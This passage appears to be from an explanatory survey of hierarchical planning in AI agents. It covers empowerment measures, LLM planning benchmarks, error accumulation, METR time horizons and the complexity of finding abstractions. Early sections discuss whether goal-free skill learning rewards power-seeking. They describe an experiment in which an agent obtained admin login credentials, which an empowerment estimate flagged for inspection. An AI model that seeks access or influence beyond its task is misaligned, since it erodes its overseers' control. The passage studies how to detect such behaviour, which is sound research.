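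### Whether these skills lead towards power

There is a reasonable argument that learning skills without a task rewards agents for gaining power. A powerful agent can achieve many different goals, and these methods reward an agent for being able to reach many different states. Song and colleagues cite a supporting result by Myers and colleagues, which shows that if rewards are spread uniformly over states, an agent's empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward it can expect.

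But the methods reward differences between skills even when those differences are trivial. Eight skills that leave a robot standing at eight slightly different angles can earn the full 3 bits, the same as eight skills that take it to eight different buildings. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishable skills need not differ meaningfully, which is partly why they added the bonus for random movement. Even so, Klissarov and colleagues report that skills learned this way tend to cover only a small area, and that later methods had to add a separate incentive for large changes.

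How designers describe the state also affects what the agent learns to influence. A simulated ant whose state consists of joint angles and positions will learn to control its body, which gives it no social or economic power. If the state included bank balances and people's decisions, the same reward would favour influence over those. The agent would still need a way to practise. The ant can try a movement thousands of times in simulation, but nobody has a comparably accurate simulator in which an agent could practise winning elections.

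A language-model agent acts on accounts, files and messages, so its empowerment may be closer to power in the ordinary sense.

### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Song and colleagues measure how much an agent's next action reveals about a later state, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. They use the agent's own behaviour, whereas the original definition of empowerment uses the best possible choice of actions. Their program, EELMA, converts the text of observations and actions into lists of numbers, then compares how well it can predict a later observation with and without the action as input. In simple grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate the measure directly, EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

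The measure works only if the agent's behaviour varies. An agent that always took the same action in a given situation would score zero, however capable it was, because its action would add no information beyond the situation itself. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which made the agents' actions vary.

On simulated websites, agents with higher empowerment generally earned more reward in three of the four domains, but shopping showed no such relationship. In an airline customer-service test, larger models had both more empowerment and more reward. In a similar retail test, where every model failed more than 90 per cent of the tasks, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

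In the experiment closest to power-seeking, the agent had to find a username and password on another page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent entered valid login details and −0.094 bits when it entered invalid ones. (The estimate can fall below zero, the minimum for true empowerment.) Logging in earned no reward, so the estimate detected a gain in access that the task score would have missed.

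The agent needed this access for its assigned task, so the experiment does not show that it wanted power for its own sake. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and they suggest using it to flag actions for closer inspection. They also note that the measure does not capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide. This is a large omission, since much of people's power depends on persuading others.

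Song and colleagues propose using EELMA's measure as a training objective, but acknowledge that such a goal-free measure could also help people make agents more capable for harmful purposes. The effect of the training would depend largely on whose empowerment it increases. Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents to empower the humans they assist. That objective would reward an agent for leaving its users with more choices, whereas training an agent to increase its own empowerment would reward it for acquiring logins whether or not its task required them.

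## Human language as a ready-made set of abstract steps

Skills that an agent learns without a task can be trivial, such as several slightly different ways of standing still. Human languages have names for a large number of more useful skills, such as "hire", "negotiate" and "build a prototype". People named these actions because they needed them often, and texts describe the steps they involve. To hire an engineer, for example, a company advertises the job, reads the applications, interviews some applicants and makes an offer.

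A language model trained on such texts can produce this breakdown without discovering it by search. In HTN planning terms, it starts with a large stock of methods that no expert had to write for it, but that nobody has checked. Words also simplify states. "The hall is booked" is true whatever the price, the colour of the walls or the name of the person who took the booking, so a planner that describes states with such sentences ignores those details unless it has a reason to consider them.

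### One task, from outline to action

Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to organise a one-day workshop for 60 people on a budget of $6,000. The case is invented, but it shows the usual stages:

1. **Abstract plan.** The model writes five steps: choose a date, book a hall, invite speakers, open registration and order lunch.
2. **Refinement.** It picks 12 June and expands the next step. To book a hall, it will list halls with at least 60 seats, compare prices, check which are free and reserve one.
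3. **Tool calls.** The agent searches the web for halls and queries the booking system of the cheapest.
4. **Feedback.** The hall costs $2,500, but another group has it on 12 June. It is free a week later.
5. **Revision.** The model moves the workshop to 19 June. Before the agent pays a deposit, it emails the main speaker to ask about the new date.

The model supplies the list of steps, a sensible order for them and the general knowledge that speakers have other commitments. Its training data cannot show whether this hall is free on 12 June, whether the speaker will accept or whether the caterer's quote fits the remaining $3,500. The agent has to find these things out, and one bad answer can force it to return to the first step.

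Some actions only inspect the current state, such as checking a calendar, while others change it, such as paying a deposit. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to test agents on tasks such as delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. An agent could inspect the state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. The agents, which ran on older models such as GPT-4o, inspected the state before only 7 per cent of the actions that changed it. GPT-4o solved at most 40 per cent of the solvable tasks when acting as an agent, compared with 78 per cent when it reasoned first and wrote a complete plan in advance.

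The environment did not cause the shortfall, because an agent could always have written the complete plan before acting. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that a separate program should check each action before it runs, rather than letting the model decide when to check. Their success rates are weak evidence about current models, but a stronger model would still have to look at the calendar.

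### Early systems that planned in words

Before large language models were common, Jiang, Gu and colleagues used sentences to connect the two levels of a learning agent (*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The agent had to arrange coloured objects in a simulated scene. The higher level chose an instruction about where one object should be relative to another, and the lower level then pushed objects for five steps to carry it out.

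The agent had 40 possible pushes to choose from, so an arrangement that takes 20 pushes has about 10^32 possible sequences. The higher level chose from 80 instructions but needed only four to cover 20 pushes, which leaves about 41 million sequences. The agent learned all three of the main tasks, which gave a reward only when every object was in place. An agent without a hierarchy learned two of them, and two other hierarchical methods failed on all three.

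To test whether language mattered, Jiang and colleagues replaced each instruction with a numerical code that carried the same information but had no sentence structure. The lower level completed about 6 instructions per attempt with codes and 21 with sentences. Sentences also helped with new combinations of words. Jiang and colleagues trained the agent on instructions that never had "red" in their first half, then tested it on instructions that did. It completed about 8 per attempt if it had learned from sentences, but fewer than one if it had learned from codes. However, the result depended on a purpose-built vocabulary, because a program generated the instructions and all of them described arrangements of these objects.

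Large language models brought a much wider vocabulary of steps. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 for plans for 88 household tasks, such as making breakfast, after showing it one example of a different task. The simulated house allowed 47,522 different steps, and plans written for it by people averaged about ten steps, so there are about 6 × 10^46 possible sequences of that length. GPT-3 wrote its plans without searching through these sequences, and human judges rated 78 per cent of its plans correct. They rated 70 per cent of the plans written by people correct, but those people could use only the simulator's own list of steps.

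But the simulator could run only 8 per cent of GPT-3's plans. Some used phrases it didn't recognise, such as "microwave the chocolate milk". Others left out steps too obvious to mention, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced each step with the most similar one on the simulator's list before GPT-3 wrote the next. The simulator could then run 73 per cent of the plans, but the judges now rated only 66 per cent correct, partly because the most similar step was sometimes the wrong one.

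A step can be on the list and still be impossible at that moment. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this in SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot with a set of ready-made skills. At every step, SayCan gives each skill a score:

score = (probability that the skill is the right next step) × (probability that it will succeed from here)

The language model provides the first number, and a value function trained on attempts at each skill provides the second. Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the model rates "pick up a sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If no sponge is in view, picking one up might have a 0.1 chance of success and finding one a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

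SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84 per cent of 101 instructions in a practice kitchen, and the robot completed 74 per cent of them. When SayCan ignored each skill's chance of success, it chose a correct series for 67 per cent. Because SayCan scores each skill once per step, its computation grows in proportion to the length of the plan. But it never looks ahead, so it could put a book in front of the object it has to fetch next, as the one-armed robot in Wolfe, Marthi and Russell's example might.

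### The objection that models retrieve plans and cannot make them

The best-known criticism of language-model planners also centres on interactions between steps. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) divide planning into two parts. A planner must know the available actions and the standard ways to break tasks down. It must then assemble that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. They accept that language models are a rich source of this knowledge, but argue that many papers had mistaken supplying it for assembling a plan.

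Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of a wedding plan. A list that includes booking a venue and hiring a caterer looks complete to a reader who doesn't have to carry it out, but these steps can conflict if, for example, the venue allows only its own caterer. They add that some apparently successful tests used tasks whose steps hardly interacted, or had a person who kept correcting the model until the plan worked.

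*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to separate the two abilities. It takes problems from classical planning, states all the rules in the prompt and uses a program to check the answers. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand that can hold one block at a time has to build a particular stack. The basic test accepts any valid plan, so when GPT-4 once used six actions to build a stack that needed four, the program marked it correct.

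The benchmark also includes disguised problems, which replace the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. This does not affect a classical planner, because the rules still connect the actions in the same way, but a model that relies on remembered descriptions of stacking blocks loses its main source of help.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best ordinary language model solved 63 per cent of 600 small Blocksworld problems, but no such model reached 5 per cent when misleading words replaced the usual ones. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent even when the prompt explained what each misleading word stood for. The paper also reports results for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems, 53 per cent of those with misleading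 words and 37 per cent of those with random strings, but only 24 per cent of a set of larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 steps.

Having a model check its own work did not help either. In one experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them, and it sometimes rejected a correct solution and went on to give a wrong one. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed a loop in which the model suggests plans and separate programs test them and report the faults. Any plan that passes is correct by those programs' criteria, but the loop can find only plans that the model suggests.

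### How newer models score

Those scores no longer describe the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests language models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, and has since been extended to a 2026 model. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table compares them with Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition. That planner had up to 30 minutes per problem.

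| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Meaningful names still help every language model in the table, but the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, loses only 6 per cent of its solutions without them. Its written reasoning shows that in four domains it often recognised familiar problems despite the random names, for example by identifying a puzzle about pushing boxes from the structure of the rules. In the other four it never named the domain, yet it solved 134 problems with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary ones. Familiar words and recognised puzzles therefore explain only part of its success.

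Part of the rest may come from general strategies. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes more moves than necessary but avoids most of the search. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the models need large clusters of specialised chips, while the classical planners run on a single processor core.

Results on PlanBench itself vary more between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent of the disguised Blocksworld problems without help, while GPT-5.4 solved 33 per cent. This large gap may reflect differences in how much the models reasoned before answering as well as in their abilities.

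They also tested a loop similar to the one Kambhampati and colleagues proposed. The language model translates the request into a formal problem, a classical planner solves it, and the model uses error reports to correct its translation, for up to four rounds. With the loop, GPT-5.4 solved every disguised Blocksworld problem, but it solved only 3 per cent of a set of trip-planning problems, compared with 5 per cent alone. A classical planner can solve only the problem it receives, so a formally correct plan can still fail to meet the original request if the model mistranslated it.

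The Fifteen Puzzle, which Korf's program solved in the 1980s, is a useful test because everyday words are little help in solving it. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked language models for the complete list of moves in a single answer, without tools. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle, including those that needed 50 or 60 moves. On puzzles that needed 10 to 40 moves, only 10 to 27 per cent of their solutions were the shortest possible. On the longest puzzles, their solutions were typically more than twice as long as necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved 56 per cent of the shorter puzzles and 12 per cent of the longer ones.

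Cheng and Ling chose puzzles that can be solved with moves that each bring a tile closer to its place. Most random positions are harder, because the player has to move some tiles away from their places first. Even so, a model that writes 60 or more correct moves in a row is doing more than recalling a plan.

The strong form of the objection, that language models cannot make valid plans by themselves, is therefore wrong about the best current models. There is still reason to check their plans, since none of these models is guaranteed to answer correctly. In all these tests, the prompt also stated every rule. Nobody can write down all the rules of a market or an election, so a planner in those settings depends much more on what it has learned from text.

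### Where human concepts fail

A word's meaning can mislead a planner as well as help it. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to invent names that would make other models fail. These names cut the success of models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by more than 70 per cent. People rarely choose ordinary words to mislead, but they do stretch old words to cover new things, and a planner may then apply the old methods where they don't work.

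A name can also hide how difficult a step is. When Ahn and colleagues gave SayCan new skills for using drawers, it chose the right steps for all 21 requests, but the robot completed only 33 per cent of them. In a written plan, "open the drawer" looks no harder than "go to the drawer", and "win the election" takes no more words than "book the hall". A language model can write a ten-step plan for becoming president, but the plan's shortness is no evidence that anyone could carry it out. In Bacchus and Yang's terms, the words supply an abstract plan but not p, the probability that the planner can refine it.

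Texts do contain some evidence about p, since people write about failed campaigns and bankrupt companies. But earlier models often failed to recognise impossible tasks, even when they were given the complete rules. Given 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised impossible tasks in only 9 per cent of attempts. A planner with this weakness could spend a long time adding detail to an outline that cannot work.

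Human concepts also reflect human abilities. A language model asked how a robot would fetch an apple may suggest that it go to a shop and buy one, which a person can do but the robot may not be able to. Human concepts can also reflect limits that an AI system doesn't have. People hire a team because one person can't do everything at once, and they read a sample of the documents because nobody has time to read them all. An AI system that can run many copies of itself may need neither step. If it follows the human breakdown anyway, it will have a workable plan but may miss a quicker one, which is a form of value loss.

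This matters less when the plan depends on human institutions, because the words are part of how those institutions work. A bank opens an account only after someone applies, proves their identity and signs a contract. Even a very capable planner has to complete those steps or find a way around them, and the rules and many of the ways around them are written down. Inherited concepts are therefore likely to fit business and politics better than, say, the control of an unfamiliar machine.

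The abstract steps in human language are least useful for tasks nobody has written about. People usually name an action after they have done it many times, so a new field has few words for its large steps. General terms such as "build a prototype" still apply, but existing texts don't show how to break them into smaller steps for a device nobody has built. The planner has to find its own abstractions, for example by looking for bottlenecks. It could also compress its earlier solutions, as DreamCoder did, and keep pieces that people have no word for.

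Abstractions without names are not necessarily worse. The codes that did badly in the 2019 experiment lacked sentence structure as well as words, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether an agent could learn abstractions with that structure without learning from language. But such abstractions would be harder for people to supervise. Klissarov and colleagues note that people can follow and correct a robot's plan when its steps are skills such as "descend to the first floor". They could not easily do that if the steps were forces applied at the joints, or large steps that only the planner could interpret.

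## Carrying out long plans: how errors accumulate and how long AI agents last

A planner that has found a good plan still has to carry it out, and it can fail at any step. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At 99 per cent reliability per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts.

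Abstraction makes a plan easier to find, but the agent still has to carry out every step. For example, Knoblock's hierarchy reduces the search to 1,701 sequences for a plan that still takes 64 steps to execute. A hierarchy can also help with execution by dividing the plan into parts that the agent can check separately.

### Checking and retrying each subtask

Suppose the agent divides its 100 steps into ten subtasks of ten steps. It completes each subtask without error about 90 per cent of the time. If it checks each result and can make up to three attempts, the chance that all three attempts at a given subtask fail is less than one in a thousand. The table compares this with other ways of handling errors.

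| How the agent handles errors | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| No checks | 37% |
| Checks only at the end, with up to three attempts at the whole plan | 75% |
| Checks each subtask, with up to three attempts at each | 99% |
| The same, but the checks miss a fifth of failures | 81% |
| The same, but a tenth of failures cannot be undone | 89% |
| The same, but every retry repeats the original mistake | 37% |

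The agent also performs fewer steps if it checks each subtask, about 110 on average, compared with about 204 if it checks only at the end and restarts the plan when the check fails.

The last three rows show how much depends on the kind of error. An agent organising a workshop might book the hall for the wrong day and notice only when the guests arrive. It might pay a deposit that it can't get back. Or it might misread the caterer's price list in the same way on every attempt, so that retrying doesn't help.

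### Long execution with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied execution separately from planning by giving language models a task in which the plan, a list of words, was supplied. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. In every turn the model received a word from the list, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

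If the error rate stays constant, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. For s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps at 99 per cent reliability and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore greatly extend the tasks a model can finish.

In the experiment, the error rate rose as the task went on. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own errors, so they edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Errors of this kind are not independent,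 so p^n overestimates the chance of success.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. At 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one in every 9,750 steps. These are 2025 models, and adding up a list is much simpler than most real work, where the right action depends on what has happened so far.

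### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took checking to an extreme. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It used three methods:

1. It made every move a separate subtask. A fresh call to a language model received the current position and returned one move and the position that would follow.
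2. It repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.
3. It discarded responses with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that makes a formatting error is more likely to have reasoned badly too.

In the worst case, all the wrong answers are the same. If each call is right with probability p, the vote then picks the correct answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

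With p at 99 per cent and a lead of three votes, the system would make about one error on average in the whole puzzle and would have a 34 per cent chance of making none. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99 per cent and takes only about four calls per move. Relatively small models without extended reasoning were good enough for the task.

Voting works only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of four votes reduces its chance of being right to about 16 per cent. Large subtasks also make voting less effective, because a model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time writes a sequence of 100 moves correctly only 37 per cent of the time.

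Using a fresh call for each move also keeps the model from imitating its earlier errors, a tendency that Sinha and colleagues found. *LEAD* (2026), which tests step-by-step isolation on the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping coloured pieces, gives this as the main benefit of isolation. But a call has no history to compare its input with, so if it receives a position that is legal but wrong, it will carry on from there.

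MAKER's success is evidence about executing a plan, not about discovering abstractions, because people supplied the method for solving the puzzle and decided that one move would count as one step. Meyerson and colleagues describe automatically finding the best way to divide a task as an open question. The Tower of Hanoi also lets the system compare several answers before it commits to a move. An agent negotiating a contract can compare drafts in the same way, but it can't use voting to determine how the other side will respond.

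### METR's measure of task length

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people first attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

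chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human working time and β sets how steeply success declines. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR wants a long task to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

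Measured time horizons grew quickly in 2026, but the estimates also became less certain. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

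In November, METR added much longer tasks to the measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

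"A working week" is a rough figure, because most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. Even in the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so the rate at which horizons are growing is more certain than their length.

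Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending AI time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

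### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (measured in human time), its success rate falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

The 50 per cent horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would complete a quarter of 80-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about 13 hours, or a third of its half-life.

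A constant failure rate was a good first approximation, but it predicts 80 per cent horizons three times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, and Kwa and colleagues had measured them as four to six times shorter. By the measured ratio, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of only about 7 to 10 hours. Later analyses let the rate rise or fall during a task, and a falling rate fitted better. In 2026 Ord accepted that the rate is probably not constant, and concluded that it declines as a task goes on.

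Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because the tasks at each length are different tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of failing in each hour of some tasks and a 5 per cent chance in each hour of others, with equal numbers of both kinds at every length. It completes 72.5 per cent of one-hour tasks, which looks like a failure rate of 27.5 per cent in the first hour. It completes 44 per cent of four-hour tasks and 40 per cent of five-hour tasks, which looks like a failure rate of about 8 per cent in the fifth hour. The apparent rate falls because almost all the successes on longer tasks are on the easier kind, even though the agent's failure rate stays constant within each task.

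Results from repeated attempts support the idea that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. If the agent has an even chance of success on each attempt at those tasks, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50 per cent to 58 per cent. The rate would rise to 75 per cent if the agent had an even chance on every task and its attempts were independent.

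Zhao also tested whether the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task. Any reading of METR's curve as a failure rate over time assumes that it is. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps shared by the short and long versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. The task was artificial, but the result is a reason to be cautious about predicting whether a long plan will succeed from success rates measured separately for its parts.

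### Tests where the agent has to decide what to do

Unlike METR's original tasks, running a business doesn't come with clear instructions or a program that can score the result. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, and the better models of early 2025 usually made a profit. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive, and the models rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with running out of memory.

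Much stronger models still have trouble with work whose quality is hard to judge. METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

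Data from inside AI companies also indicate shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. According to Faisal's account, the 80 per cent horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison converts scores from another index into METR horizons, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the conversion alone.

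These results fit the calculation about subtasks. An agent can often test its work as it goes and correct mistakes when a program can score the result. If nobody can tell quickly whether a step went well, more errors go undetected, and dividing the plan into parts helps less. The results do not separate bad plans from bad execution, because an agent whose test design is useless may have chosen a poor idea or carried out a good one carelessly.

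### Whether long tasks require hierarchical planning

An agent can complete a long task without planning hierarchically. MAKER made more than a million correct moves, but each model call chose only the next move, and no part of the system contained an abstract plan. An agent repairing software can also make a lot of progress by running the tests, fixing the first error and running them again. It may instead follow a procedure it learned in training.

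Human working time is also a poor measure of a plan's depth. An agent may make only a few decisions when it writes, in one attempt, a program that would take a person a day. METR's longest tasks are still relevant to the search barrier because the agent has to find its own route to the goal. Success shows that the number of possible action sequences didn't stop the agent, but not whether it relied on hierarchy, step-by-step correction or remembered knowledge.

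Researchers could separate these explanations better by changing one fact halfway through a task, such as the date a hall is free. A hierarchical planner should revise the steps that depend on the date and keep the rest of its outline, while an agent that only reacts to its present situation would have no outline to keep. Researchers could also compare tasks of equal length that do and don't divide into independent parts. An agent's written outline is weaker evidence of hierarchical planning, because the agent may not use it when choosing its actions.

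## The cost of finding good abstractions

An agent that plans hierarchically needs large steps, and finding good ones takes work. If it takes as much work as the search it replaces, hierarchy only shifts the work from planning to finding the steps. Worst-case proofs lend some support to this objection. For a particular planner, though, it matters more how many tasks can use the same steps and who has already done the work of finding them.

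### Choosing the fewest options

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, looked for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes. They considered only options that start in one particular state and end in another. Without some restriction, a single option that follows the best policy would be a trivial answer.

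Finding the smallest set of options (actions that span several steps) that lets planning finish within a given number of passes is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof starts from set cover, which is also NP-hard. Suppose a company wants to serve five towns from as few depots as possible, and each depot can reach only some of the towns. In the matching planning problem, each town leads to the depots that can serve it, and each depot is two steps from the goal. With primitive actions alone, value iteration needs three passes to get the values of the towns right. An option that goes straight from a depot to the goal cuts this to two passes for every town the depot serves. The smallest set of options that lets planning finish in two passes therefore corresponds to the smallest set of depots, so a fast way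 to choose options would also be a fast way to solve set cover.

Value iteration takes polynomial time in the number of states. Unless P = NP, choosing the best options for a task is harder than solving the task without them. Jinnai and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard when the options have to serve a range of tasks. They also cite a similar result by Even-Dar and Mansour for state abstraction, where the problem is to find the smallest model that keeps the value loss within a limit.

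Accepting a nearly minimal set of options makes the problem only partly easier. When actions are deterministic, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of the minimum smaller than roughly the logarithm of the problem's size, and when outcomes are random, none can guarantee much better than taking every candidate option.

For the case with certain results, Jinnai and colleagues give an algorithm that comes close to this limit:

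1. Solve the task and record how many passes each state needed.
2. For each state where an option to the goal could start, list the states that would then settle within the allowed number of passes.
3. Use a standard approximation method for set cover to pick starting states until the lists cover every state.

On a map with 10,000 states, the algorithm could return about ten times as many options as necessary. It has to solve the task before it can find options that make solving it faster. Jinnai and colleagues say it is not practical for planning and offer it as a benchmark for methods that need less computation.

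Jinnai and colleagues applied the yardstick to a four-room grid and an open grid of nine squares by nine. To find the best set they had to try every combination, and within ten minutes they could do this only for sets of up to four options, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. The open grid has about 1.6 million sets of four and 29 billion sets of eight, even counting only options that end at the goal. The approximation algorithm found sets of any size within a few minutes, and they were nearly as good as the best. Options placed at the squares with the highest betweenness were also nearly as good, especially when there were few options, although the researchers reported only the best subset of those squares. The best starting squares in the four-room grid were close to the doorways.

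They also found that adding options one at a time, as most skill libraries do, can miss the best set. In a six-state example, the best single option is not part of the best pair. In some problems, the option this method picks may not reduce the number of passes at all.

### Choosing the best order for ALPINE

The same covering problem makes it hard to choose a hierarchy for ALPINE, whose rules often don't determine which facts go on which level. Bäckström and Jonsson imagine a goal that the planner can reach in two ways, each with its own preparations. One set of preparations has a known length, and the length of the other is the answer to a set-cover problem.

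The hierarchy restores one route's preparations before the other's. The planner then chooses the route whose preparations are still missing, because that route appears to need none. A traveller who had looked up the train fare but not the cost of driving might choose the car for the same reason. To order the levels well, the designer has to know which route is shorter, which requires solving the set-cover problem.

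Bäckström and Jonsson extend the proof to approximate answers. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can always choose an order that keeps the plan within a fixed multiple of the shortest length. This is a problem for Knoblock's linear search, which requires the plan to stay within such a multiple. But the result covers only hierarchies built by ALPINE's rules, which a designer who knows the problem can ignore.

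### What the proofs leave open

NP-hardness is weak evidence of how hard typical cases are, and a planner seldom needs the best answer. Suppose four well-chosen six-step options would be enough for a 24-step plan, but the planner has 40, ten times as many as it needs. With four primitive actions as well, it has 44 choices at each of four decisions, or about 3.7 million sequences to search. Flat search would cover about 75 million times as many.

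For very large problems, the proofs understate the difficulty. A method counts as fast in them if its running time is polynomial in the number of states, but in a large enough world a planner cannot make even one pass through the states. It has to find its abstractions from a small sample of the world, where the guarantees for Jinnai and colleagues' algorithm do not apply.

### Which complexity assumptions still stand

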